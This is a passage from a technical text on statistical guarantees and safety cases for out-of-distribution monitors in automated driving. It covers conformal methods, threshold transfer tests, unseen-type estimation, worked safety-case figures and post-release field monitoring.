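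Angelopoulos and colleagues applied *Learn then Test* to an OOD detector for small photographs in ten classes. They limited false alarms to 5% and the classifier's errors on accepted images to 1%, with a 10% risk of exceeding either limit. The detector also flagged more than 99% of 10,000 images from another collection, but the statistical guarantee does not cover this detection rate, which was measured on one out-distribution. A supplier that advertises a monitor "with guarantees" may be guaranteeing only the false alarm rate.

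### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, instead limit the average loss on the next encounter. If each missed costume counts as a loss of 1, developers choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(misses in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 costumes and a 5% limit, the threshold may miss at most four.

*Learn then Test* gives high confidence that the chosen threshold keeps the miss rate within its limit. Conformal risk control limits only the average miss rate, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the next encounter and the calibration data. If many teams each calibrated a monitor on 99 costumes and allowed four misses, their average miss rate would be 5%, but about 44% of the teams would have a true miss rate above 5%, and one in 20 would have a rate above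 9%. If a manufacturer calibrates once and sells 100,000 cars, all of them have the same monitor, and its true miss rate may be one of the high ones.

The method also requires a loss that never increases as the monitor becomes more cautious. A loss that counts missed costumes meets this condition, but the vehicle's residual hazard does not, because a more cautious monitor also causes more needless braking. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, conformal risk control can allow an average loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) finds that the proof depends on stability, and that a never-increasing loss is one way to ensure it. *Learn then Test* does not require such a loss.

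### Why the guarantees do not extend to other data

*Learn then Test* assumes that calibration data and future encounters are independent draws from one distribution. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same in any order. The next encounter could then swap places with any recorded one without changing the probabilities. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that practical data may not be exchangeable.

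The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If encounters are independent and this distance between calibration and road data is 0.1, a 5% limit on the average miss rate rises to 15%. If developers calibrate the monitor only on costumes and the car meets only overturned lorries, the distance is 1, and the guarantee would still hold if the monitor missed every lorry.

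Developers can restore the guarantee for some shifts by reweighting the calibration data. If dusk encounters are twice as common on the road as in the calibration data, each dusk encounter in that data counts double. But developers must know or estimate how the frequencies differ, and reweighting cannot account for kinds of objects missing from the calibration data.

### Moving a threshold between conditions

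Patel and Jung tested whether thresholds chosen with *Learn then Test* still work in other conditions. They used a threshold to reject uncertain detections from a lidar object detector, so that fewer wrong ones reach the car's path-planning software. They did not test OOD detection, nor did they test for missed objects, since a car the detector misses produces no detection to reject. But an OOD monitor has the same statistical problem, because its threshold also comes from data recorded under particular conditions.

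One ensemble of four networks was trained on KITTI and another on nuScenes, both public driving datasets. Of the two uncertainty scores, one rises when the networks disagree about a car's position and size, and the other rises when they are less confident that a car is there. A detection counts as wrong if it does not match an annotated car closely enough.

The researchers chose each threshold under one condition and tested it under another. They paired nearby cars with distant ones, clear weather with rain, and KITTI with nuScenes, each of which had its own detector, and they tested every pair both ways. They set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% on the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames, and looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. For each move, a 95% confidence interval could show that this share met the limit, show that it exceeded the limit, or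 leave the result undecided.

Each evaluation had 240 outcomes. The researchers could decide 168 from the data when they treated frames as independent, but only five when they treated recorded sequences as independent. All five were on nuScenes, and each showed only that a threshold met the 10% limit.

The nuScenes and KITTI validation sets contain too few sequences to choose and test a threshold at the 1% limit. Choosing one requires at least 299 sequences without a wrong accepted detection, and testing it requires another 368. The nuScenes set has 150 sequences, only 24 of which show rain in daylight, and the KITTI set has 45. An undecided outcome means that the data cannot show whether a threshold meets the limit.

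The frame-based results overstate the evidence, but they show how a threshold can fail. In each of the following moves, the threshold exceeded at least one of the limits when results were counted by frame.

| Move | AUROC | Share of all detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
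| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the average share of wrong detections among accepted ones rose from 9% to 17%, although the AUROC did not fall. AUROC cannot show such a change because it does not depend on how common wrong detections are. If a threshold accepts 10% of wrong detections and 50% of correct ones, and 33 of 100 detections are wrong, about 9% of the accepted ones are wrong. If 42 are wrong, that share rises to about 13%, although the threshold separates the two groups equally well. In the real data, the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames. Patel and Jung do not claim that rain caused the change, since the rain sequences also differed in location and traffic.

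The AUROC was considerably higher on KITTI than on nuScenes, but the threshold failed on KITTI because uncertainty scores were generally lower there. At the 10% limit, the threshold accepted about 25% of wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

When frames were again the unit counted, thresholds that met the 1% limit after a move kept at most 29% of correct detections. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so a threshold can meet the limit by rejecting almost every detection. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target for missed objects. Their exact figures may not apply to commercial detectors, partly because the nuScenes networks were trained for only about half the usual time and found 40% of annotated cars. The shortage of independent sequences, however, would affect any detector tested on these validation sets.

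### Holding out whole categories

Testing a monitor on a named kind of unknown does not cover what ISO 21448 calls unknown hazardous scenarios. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) calls complete ignorance of a relevant aspect of a system "ontological uncertainty", and argues that it can never be ruled out for a vehicle in an open environment.

Testers can simulate an unknown category by removing a whole known category, such as animals, from the development data and then testing the monitor on it. They repeat this with other categories. This assumes that future unknown categories resemble the removed ones, as if both came from the same population.

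Under this assumption, each category counts as one independent sample. If a monitor succeeds on all ten held-out categories, testers can claim at 95% confidence only that it would succeed on at least 74% of new ones. To claim 90%, they need 29 categories with no failures. If success means a detection rate of at least 90%, each category also needs at least 29 encounters, for a total of at least 841.

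The assumption is hard to defend because developers can hold out only categories they have thought of and recorded, and those may be easier to detect than the ones they overlooked. After training on cups and skyscrapers, for example, Li, Lu and colleagues' network recognised bottles as unfamiliar but not hamsters. A monitor that uses a broadly pretrained vision model may also have learned about the held-out animals from that model's training images.

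### Searching for the worst case

A random sample of unfamiliar images may not include the one that a monitor handles worst. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to search for it. Software alters the geometry or colours of an unfamiliar image, or generates a new image of the same kind. A random search then favours images that the monitor gives low unfamiliarity scores, and keeps the one with the lowest score.

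The table shows the AUROC for three of the detectors tested with a ten-class photo collection as familiar data and images of house numbers as unfamiliar data.

| Detector | Ordinary test images | Worst geometry | Worst colours | Worst generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

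Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to be less confident on extra unfamiliar images, and CSI combines several scores from features learned without labels. Both methods and the Mahalanobis detector look nearly perfect on ordinary test images, but the Mahalanobis detector falls far below chance on worst-case generated images. CSI is not fully robust either, and its AUROC falls from 0.890 to 0.484 with faces as the unfamiliar images.

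A search can prove that a monitor has a weakness. Testers can treat an unsuccessful search as evidence of safety only if they assume that the software can produce the relevant variations and that the search would find the worst of them. Software that varies house numbers cannot produce an image of an overturned lorry. The worst-case AUROC also does not measure how often a car would encounter the images that produced it.

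### Synthetic scenes

Simulation can produce situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use a language model on a laptop to propose scenes from a description of the system, its requirements and its environment. A second model criticises each proposal, and the simulator runs the revised scene. The results determine whether the first model then generates similar scenes or different ones. Grouping the failures can then help engineers identify triggering conditions.

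This approach could turn an unknown scenario into a known one, which is valuable under ISO 21448. Using it to estimate a detection rate requires more because, as Hodge and colleagues note, the simulation must accurately represent the real world. For an OOD monitor, this includes image details that people hardly notice, because the monitor may react to artificial textures rather than to the costume. Testers can check for this by running the monitor on the same simulated street without the costumed pedestrian.

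The scenes would also have to occur in realistic proportions. If a monitor misses 5% of the scenes that a model generated to be difficult, its miss rate on the road could be higher or lower. A language model may propose situations that the engineers overlooked, but nobody knows how likely it is to propose the ones that matter.

### Estimating how often unseen types will appear

Good–Turing estimation gives the probability that the next encounter will be of a type not yet in the data. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), Good and Turing developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If n encounters include f₁ types that appear exactly once, the estimate is

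P(next type is unseen) ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, suppose we remove one of the n encounters at random and treat it as the next one. Its type is missing from the remaining data only if that type appeared exactly once. If f₁ types appeared exactly once, the probability of choosing such an encounter is f₁/n.

Suppose a fleet records 40,000 encounters with objects on the road, including 12 types that appear only once. The estimated chance that the next encounter involves an unseen type is 12/40,000, or about 1 in 3,300. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) examines the estimate's bias, which here is at most 1/40,000. Random variation matters more, because if the expected count is 12, anything from 6 to 18 would be unsurprising, and the estimate could easily have been 50% lower or higher.

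The method assumes that encounters are independent and that future driving resembles the recorded driving. If the fleet recorded only in summer, the estimate does not cover snowploughs. The method requires a fixed definition of a type. If engineers divide "costume" into dinosaurs, bears and astronauts, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. Someone must also notice the unusual objects in the recordings.

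The estimate does not show whether unseen types are dangerous or whether the monitor detects them. A cautious manufacturer could assume that every encounter with an unseen type causes a hazardous error that the monitor misses. At one encounter per kilometre, that would mean 3,000 such errors per 10 million km, whereas the earlier town-driving target allowed the car to continue towards an undetected pedestrian only once in that distance. The manufacturer would therefore need other evidence that almost all unseen types are harmless or that the car handles them safely.

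Finding and fixing new types may barely reduce the total probability of meeting an unfixed one. If 3,000 rare types each occur once in 10 million encounters, their combined probability is 0.0003, and 40,000 encounters would reveal about 12 of them. If developers fixed all 12, the probability of meeting one of the others would still be 0.0002988. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a "heavy tail" of triggering events, finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios may be economically infeasible.

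*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to types with less data than a chosen minimum. For example, testers cannot show a 90% detection rate for a type with fewer than 29 encounters. The probability that the next encounter belongs to such a type is roughly the share of recorded encounters whose type appears at most 29 times. If 600 of the 40,000 recorded encounters meet that condition, about 1.5% of future encounters will involve types with too few recordings to support the claim.

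Engineers may also list types they can imagine but have never recorded. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* gives an upper limit of ln(k/δ)/n for the probability of each of k such types. With 100 types, n = 40,000 encounters and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), none has a probability above about 0.00019. This limit can justify giving less attention to a particular type, but the combined probability of all 100 could be higher.

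### Conservative Bayesian estimates

Manufacturers usually know something about a monitor before they test it. Ordinary Bayesian statistics would require them to turn this knowledge into a complete probability distribution for the miss rate, most of which they would have to invent. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that they can justify, then uses the distribution consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable conclusion.

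Suppose an assessor is already confident, with probability θ, that a monitor misses at most 1% of costumes. The manufacturer wants to show that it misses at most 10%. In the least favourable case, the miss rate is either exactly 1% or just above 10%. After n independent detections without a miss, the probability that the claim is true is at least

θ × 0.99ⁿ / (θ × 0.99ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.9ⁿ)

| Initial confidence θ | Detections needed for 95% confidence |
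|---|---|
| 50% | 31 |
| 80% | 17 |
| 90% | 8 |

The test without prior beliefs needed 29. Strong prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but weak evidence does not reduce it. If the assessor starts with 95% confidence, no testing is needed, so the claim depends entirely on the reasons for that confidence.

Researchers have mainly applied the method to whole vehicles. Zhao, Robu and colleagues argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that prior knowledge can help considerably if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety. Their follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), finds that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) agrees that high initial confidence could make the testing feasible, but says the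 software tested must be the same version that the claim covers.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the method to a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Its illustrative log contains 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed hazards. The monitor is right 99.992% of the time, but its detection rate could be much lower. If only 20 decisions required intervention, it detected 90% of the hazards. If the log also didn't show which of the four errors were missed hazards, the detection rate could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

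Salako and Muhammad show that conclusions drawn from such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor makes pessimistic assumptions about the errors. They also note that successive decisions are at best approximately independent and that it is difficult to establish whether an intervention was necessary. Judging whether the car needed to brake requires reconstructing what would have happened if it had continued.

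Earlier tests on similar monitors could justify some initial confidence for a named kind of unknown. For kinds nobody has named, the manufacturer would need evidence about how monitors perform on surprises in general, such as a record of unfamiliar objects that earlier vehicles encountered after release. A record of only the monitor's alarms would not be enough, because it would leave out every object the monitor failed to flag.

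## Building and judging the safety case

A manufacturer that relies on a monitor must state how much risk the monitor removes and give an assessor reasons to believe the figure. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, assign these tasks to different parts of the safety case. The risk argument traces how the car's safety measures reduce each hazard, and the confidence argument gives reasons to trust the risk argument. For example, the claim that a monitor prevents three in four failures of some kind belongs to the risk argument, while the claim that test dummies looked like people to the monitor belongs to the confidence argument.

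*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier warning that engineers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. A team whose monitor has a high AUROC may then claim only what that score can support, which is less than is needed to show that the car is safe.

### A safety case for driverless town driving

The following example uses invented figures. A driverless car operates in daylight in a mapped town district, at up to 40 km/h. It has a learned perception component, a rule-based lidar channel that brakes for any solid object over 30 cm tall in the car's path, and an OOD monitor whose alarm makes the car brake. The lidar channel stops the car for a pedestrian in an inflatable dinosaur costume even if the perception component reports a clear road. It might not stop the car for a person lying flat,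 or for someone in a dark, shaggy costume that reflects little laser light.

The top claim is that the car continues towards an undetected pedestrian at most ten times per 100 million km. The manufacturer estimates the failures for four groups of pedestrians.

| Pedestrian in the car's path | Failures without the monitor | Share the monitor must prevent | Failures with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
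| Ordinary appearance | 4 | None | 4 |
| Lying on the road | 4 | 75% | 1 |
| In a dark, shaggy costume | 4 | 75% | 1 |
| Any other kind | 3 | None | 3 |
| Total per 100 million km | 15 | | 9 |

The car exceeds its failure limit without the monitor, which has to prevent six failures per 100 million km. The monitor gets no credit for ordinary-looking pedestrians, because they look familiar, or for kinds of pedestrian that nobody has named and tested.

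ISO 21448 also requires that no known scenario puts specific road users at unreasonable risk, so meeting the total is not enough. The manufacturer estimates that the car encounters 40 people lying in its path per 100 million km. If it fails to brake for one of the 40, a person who has collapsed in the road faces a 1-in-40 chance that the car will not stop. The assessor has to decide whether that risk is reasonable.

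The estimate of 40 is also uncertain, because it is based on only four such people in 10 million km of recordings. The true rate could be more than twice as high (the upper limit at 95% confidence is about nine people in the same distance). At that limit, the total in the table rises from 9 to about 10.3, and the car no longer meets its target.

To support the 75% figure, testers stage encounters with dummies until the perception component and the lidar channel have failed together in 30 of them. At a joint failure rate of one in ten, this takes about 300 encounters for each kind of pedestrian. If the car still brakes in time in at least 27 of the 30, the claim holds at 95% confidence. The test counts timely braking instead of alarms, so the result includes the fallback. An assessor should check that the encounters are independent and use different dummies and streets. The confidence that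 both 75% claims are true may be only 90%.

Needless braking has its own limit of once per 100,000 km. About 300,000 km of driving without needless braking would support this limit at 95% confidence, provided the test routes contain as many odd but harmless objects as the district does.

The claim about "any other kind" of pedestrian is the hardest to support. Testing it directly would require driving 100 million km without such a failure, which would take a fleet of fifty test cars about 45 years.

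All these claims assume that the car on the road has the same software and camera as the test car, that the district holds no carnival while the car is driving, and that people come into view early enough for the car to stop. If developers retrain the perception component, the 30 staged failures no longer represent the remaining failures, so testers have to repeat the encounters.

### Options when detection is unproven

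If the car brakes in only 20 of the 30 encounters, or the tests never take place, the manufacturer could give the monitor no credit and meet the target without it. In the example, developers would have to remove at least five failures per 100 million km in other ways, such as training the detector on people lying down. Pedestrians would still benefit from the monitor, and leaving that benefit out of the calculation makes the risk estimate more cautious, though critics may object that this treats real protection as worthless and tempts managers to remove it.

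An assessor could accept this option under ISO 21448 if the residual risk meets the criterion with the monitor off and needless braking stays within its limit with the monitor on. An alarm during a test drive can prevent a failure that testers need to count, so they have to replay each alarm and work out what the car would have done without it.

Another option is to claim credit only for the kinds of unfamiliar pedestrian that have been tested, as in the worked case, and to use validation driving to bound the risk from the rest. Once the manufacturer has identified people lying on the road as a danger, for example, they are a known hazardous scenario under ISO 21448, and tests on them belong under clause 10. Even good results on those tests are not evidence about the unknown scenarios in clause 11.

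The manufacturer can shorten the driving needed for clause 11 by counting harmless failures, such as missing a pedestrian at the roadside. Suppose the car passes 500 pedestrians at the roadside for each one in its path. A limit of three in-path misses per 100 million km then corresponds to 1,500 roadside misses, and 200,000 km without a roadside miss would support that limit at 95% confidence. This works only if the car is equally likely to miss a pedestrian at the roadside and one in its path. Reviewers also have to find every pedestrian in the recordings, including those the car missed.

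Developers who can stage 300 encounters with people lying down should also train the detector on them. The remaining failures may then be few enough that the safety case doesn't need credit for the monitor. If some remain and the manufacturer still wants that credit, it needs new encounters that neither the detector nor the monitor has trained on. An assessor could accept this option if each kind of pedestrian is defined precisely enough to decide whether a given person belongs to it, and if driving data bound the failures outside those kinds.

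The manufacturer could also narrow the ODD, but excluding a condition helps only if the car or its operator can recognise it. An operator can look up festival dates, but a rule that excludes people in costume would require the car to detect them first. Developers can also restrict the car's behaviour. In an example by Werling and colleagues, the simulated risk from intruders entering the car's lane was too high with congested traffic in the next lane, so the developers limited how much faster the car could drive than that traffic.

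A narrow ODD may make a system's safety easier to defend but the system harder to sell. Besides being limited to 60 km/h, BMW's level 3 system did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, or in rainy or wintry conditions below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). BMW dropped it from the revised 7 Series because demand was too low to make it profitable. auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege* also mentions the limited range of use, the costly sensors and the extensive validation and monitoring. These are serious problems for the manufacturer, but they do not weaken the safety argument. An assessor could accept a narrower ODD under ISO 21448 if the car reliably detects its limits and responds safely when it reaches them.

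Adding an independent sensing channel keeps the ODD wider. For instance, a thermal camera responds to body heat and could detect a person lying on the road. But a thick costume might hide that heat and may also defeat the lidar. The manufacturer would have to show how often all channels fail in the same encounter, and could use the staged tests to do this.

Finally, the manufacturer could disconnect the alarm from the brakes and use the monitor only to collect data. If the car then hit someone, the recording might show that the alarm had gone off and the car had not braked. Loba and colleagues point out that liability cases will scrutinize a manufacturer's reasoning again. The manufacturer could reply that braking on every alarm might have injured more people, and that it had set out in advance what evidence would justify connecting the alarm. Data collection supports field monitoring under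 clause 13 but does not reduce risk at release. An assessor could accept a monitor used this way only if the rest of the car already meets the acceptance criterion.

### The SMIRK safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. They followed AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York that produces 34 pieces of evidence. They kept the ODD minimal, with a rural road on a clear day, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

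When radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder trained to reconstruct familiar images checks the region around the object. The car brakes only if the region looks familiar and the detection passes a set of plausibility rules. An OOD alarm therefore prevents braking, whereas in the town-driving example it causes braking. This is meant to avoid "ghost braking" for objects the detector mistakes for people. The autoencoder cannot help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because it runs only after a detection.

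Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on separate verification data.

| Measure | Detector alone | With OOD detector | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, up to 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians, up to 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |

SMIRK needs the OOD detector to meet the limit on false detections, and the detector rejected every geometric shape in the test. But the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927 (the paper also gives 2,972). About 92% of the additional misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. The people in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so his work clothes are a likely cause.

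The average understates how badly this affects the worker. The verification data contain three human figures in equal numbers of scenarios. If the worker appears in a third of the images within 50 metres, SMIRK misses him in about 8% of them, which is above the 7% limit. SMIRK also treats an object as anomalous for the rest of the encounter after a single alarm, so one false alarm can prevent braking altogether. The car nevertheless braked at the first opportunity in all 25 simulated encounters, four of which involved the worker. It hit two pedestrians, who had started only 15 and 20 metres away.

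Borg and colleagues also report that the autoencoder, when given whole images, responded to nightfall and heavy fog but could not pick out the geometric shapes because the background outweighed them. They therefore gave it only the region around the detected object. Its results were still unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

This safety case does test the OOD detector's contribution, including the pedestrians it causes the system to miss. But the evidence that it recognises unfamiliar objects comes from spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids in one simulator. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulated examples of this kind have very limited variety. The results support a claim about those shapes in that simulator, but they are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a real road.

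### The demand for a rigorous design method

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, argue that the usual performance metrics cannot establish a safety claim. Calibration error, for example, measures whether a network that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. A network can do well on this measure and still make too many errors on the inputs that the OOD detector accepts. They propose four requirements instead:

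- The OOD detector accepts only inputs from within the operating domain that people have specified.
- If the system reports that it is uncertain, its output counts as correct.
- When the network is certain, its error rate stays below a set limit.
- The OOD detector rejects every input on which the network is uncertain.

The first and last requirements concern the OOD detector itself, and testers can check each separately by looking for counterexamples. If a car is not meant to drive in snow, a snowy image that the detector accepts violates the first requirement.

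Cheng and colleagues would collect the test sample from cars sold with driver assistance, whose owners drive in all reasonable conditions. A year of such driving would include situations outside the narrower domain planned for automated driving. To decide whether a network is certain, testers would check whether its output is correct and stays the same after small random changes to the input, rather than rely on the network's own confidence. The specified domain should also refer to things an image can show. A detector is unlikely to distinguish a street in Munich from one in another German city, so it cannot enforce a Munich-only domain.

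These requirements define the detector's task more clearly than "significantly different from the training data" does. But a detector that rejects every input satisfies both of its requirements, so the method also needs a limit on needless alarms. Counterexamples are also hard to find, because a year of driving may include only a few people in costume.

Later work has taken up parts of this programme. Patel and Jung's hypothesis tests in 2026 showed how few independent sequences the public datasets contain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses traffic signs to distinguish three problems. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain but appears in too few training images. The training process may fail to learn a sign that is in the data. A manufacturer needs different evidence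 for each problem, since more data would help with the rare sign but might not fix the failure in training.

The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, which predicts missed people, comes closer to the fourth requirement. Salvi and colleagues wrote an assurance case for one scenario, a stopped car ahead, and tested whether their monitor intervenes in that scenario only when a perception error is hazardous. None of these works provides the complete method that Cheng and colleagues called for.

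### Safety concerns and Assurance 2.0

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, 2023) starts from the perception network's weaknesses. It defines a "safety concern" as the source of a functional insufficiency. One example is a network that was never trained on signs like a new type of stop sign. When the sign appears, the network may give a wrong output, and the car may fail to stop. If the network mistakes the sign for another one that also requires stopping, no hazard follows.

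The paper lists fourteen concerns in four categories, covering the open world, the data, the network and its evaluation. It mentions monitoring for unseen data as one possible mitigation, but it focuses on problems because engineers can usually evaluate a mitigation only in a specific system, so it does not argue that any monitor is adequate. Abrecht and colleagues require an argument that unknowns contribute little enough to the residual risk, and installing a monitor does not provide one. Many of the concerns can also apply to the monitor, because it is a learned component trained on a limited sample of a changing world.

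In *Assurance 2.0*, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers record in the safety case the reasons a claim might be false, called defeaters. They must either answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes the five types of argument step in Assurance 2.0. The last column of the table applies them to the town-driving case.

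| Step | What engineers do | Town-driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Make an abstract claim specific | Turn "no unreasonable risk" into ten failures per 100 million km |
| Decomposition | Split a claim into simpler ones | Set a figure for each group of pedestrians |
| Calculation | Support a claim with numbers | Add the four failure rates |
| Substitution | Replace a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | Test dummies in place of people |
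| Evidence incorporation | Connect results to a claim | Use timely braking in 27 of 30 failures |

A "side claim" justifies a step. The side claim for the substitution step would be that the monitor responds to a dummy on the road as it would to a person. A possible defeater is that the monitor reacts to the dummy's plastic surface and would not raise an alarm for a real person in the same position. Testers could investigate this by standing the dummy upright in ordinary clothes. If the monitor still raises an alarm, the result with the dummy lying down may not apply to people.

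Chen and colleagues add a scheme for finding claims missing from a safety case. They divide a self-driving vehicle's life into requirements, verification and validation, and operation after release. Within each phase, engineers consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. For a monitor, the material might be the training recordings, and the measurement might be how testers count an alarm. The scheme helps engineers ask whether the monitor is adequate at every phase, but they still need test results to answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that *Assurance 2.0* is still limited in how it measures confidence and manages residual doubt.

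### Evidence after release

Manufacturers use field monitoring under clause 13 of ISO 21448 to check the earlier risk estimate and to look for new risks as the world changes, for example when a new type of scooter appears. They have to connect what they find to the safety case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* calls for an update strategy that sets out the immediate response to an alert, how engineers assess its impact and how they correct the problem.

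UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim or one of its assumptions may be false, even if nobody has been hurt. In the town-driving case, the manufacturer expects the car to encounter four people lying in its path per 10 million km. If that rate is correct, the chance of nine or more in that distance is only about 2%, so nine could be the threshold. Other SPIs could count needless braking and late alarms.

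BMW's level 3 project illustrates how a manufacturer might organise this work. In a simplified example, Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. If unexpected incidents cluster on a stretch of road, BMW must shut the function down there under criteria set in advance. Shutting it down can be faster than retraining, and engineers do not need to understand the cause first. Werling and colleagues say the system has operated within expected norms, but they publish no figures.

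For a car with an OOD monitor, this review would cover alarms that led to such a manoeuvre. Engineers could identify false alarms and the unfamiliar objects that the monitor flagged. However, if both the detector and the monitor miss a pedestrian, the car performs no manoeuvre and the team has nothing to review. A falling number of manoeuvres could therefore mean that perception has improved or that the monitor now misses more. SPIs can have the same weakness, since a count of people lying in the road will be too low if the cars do not detect them.

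### Finding what the monitor missed

To measure misses, the manufacturer needs recordings that it selected without using the monitor's alarms. Some can come from late detections. If the perception component first reports a pedestrian at 8 metres, engineers can play the recording backwards to find out how long the pedestrian had been visible and whether the monitor raised an alarm. Others can come from moments when the lidar channel braked while the perception component reported a clear road. The manufacturer can also search recordings after a drive with slower, more accurate software, and have people label a random sample.

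Each source leaves gaps. Braking triggered by lidar doesn't reveal people the lidar also missed, and late detections don't reveal people the car never detected. Random samples avoid both problems but contain very few dangerous misses, so they mainly show errors at the roadside. Reports of collisions, insurance claims, complaints from pedestrians and interventions by remote operators come from outside the car's perception, so they can reveal cases where every sensor failed, but often only after someone has been hurt or frightened.

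Comparing two sources gives an estimate of how much both have missed. Suppose the monitor's alarms lead engineers to 60 detector errors over some period, and late detections lead them to 40. Twelve errors appear in both groups. The monitor flagged 12 of the 40 errors found without its help, which gives a detection rate of 30%. If the 60 errors it found are also 30% of the total, there were

60 / 0.3 = 200

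errors altogether. The two sources together found 88 of them, so about 112 remain unseen.

This calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to flag an error whether or not late detection reveals it. But both the monitor and the detector at close range may be more likely to catch a large pedestrian in good light than a small figure in shadow. If so, the true number of errors is above 200, and the monitor's detection rate is below 30%. A third source, such as a random sample, can help reveal this bias.

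The car must also save more than the seconds around each alarm. Saving only those seconds reduces storage costs but deletes the evidence of most misses. The manufacturer therefore has to decide before release which other events will trigger a recording and how much ordinary driving to save at random.
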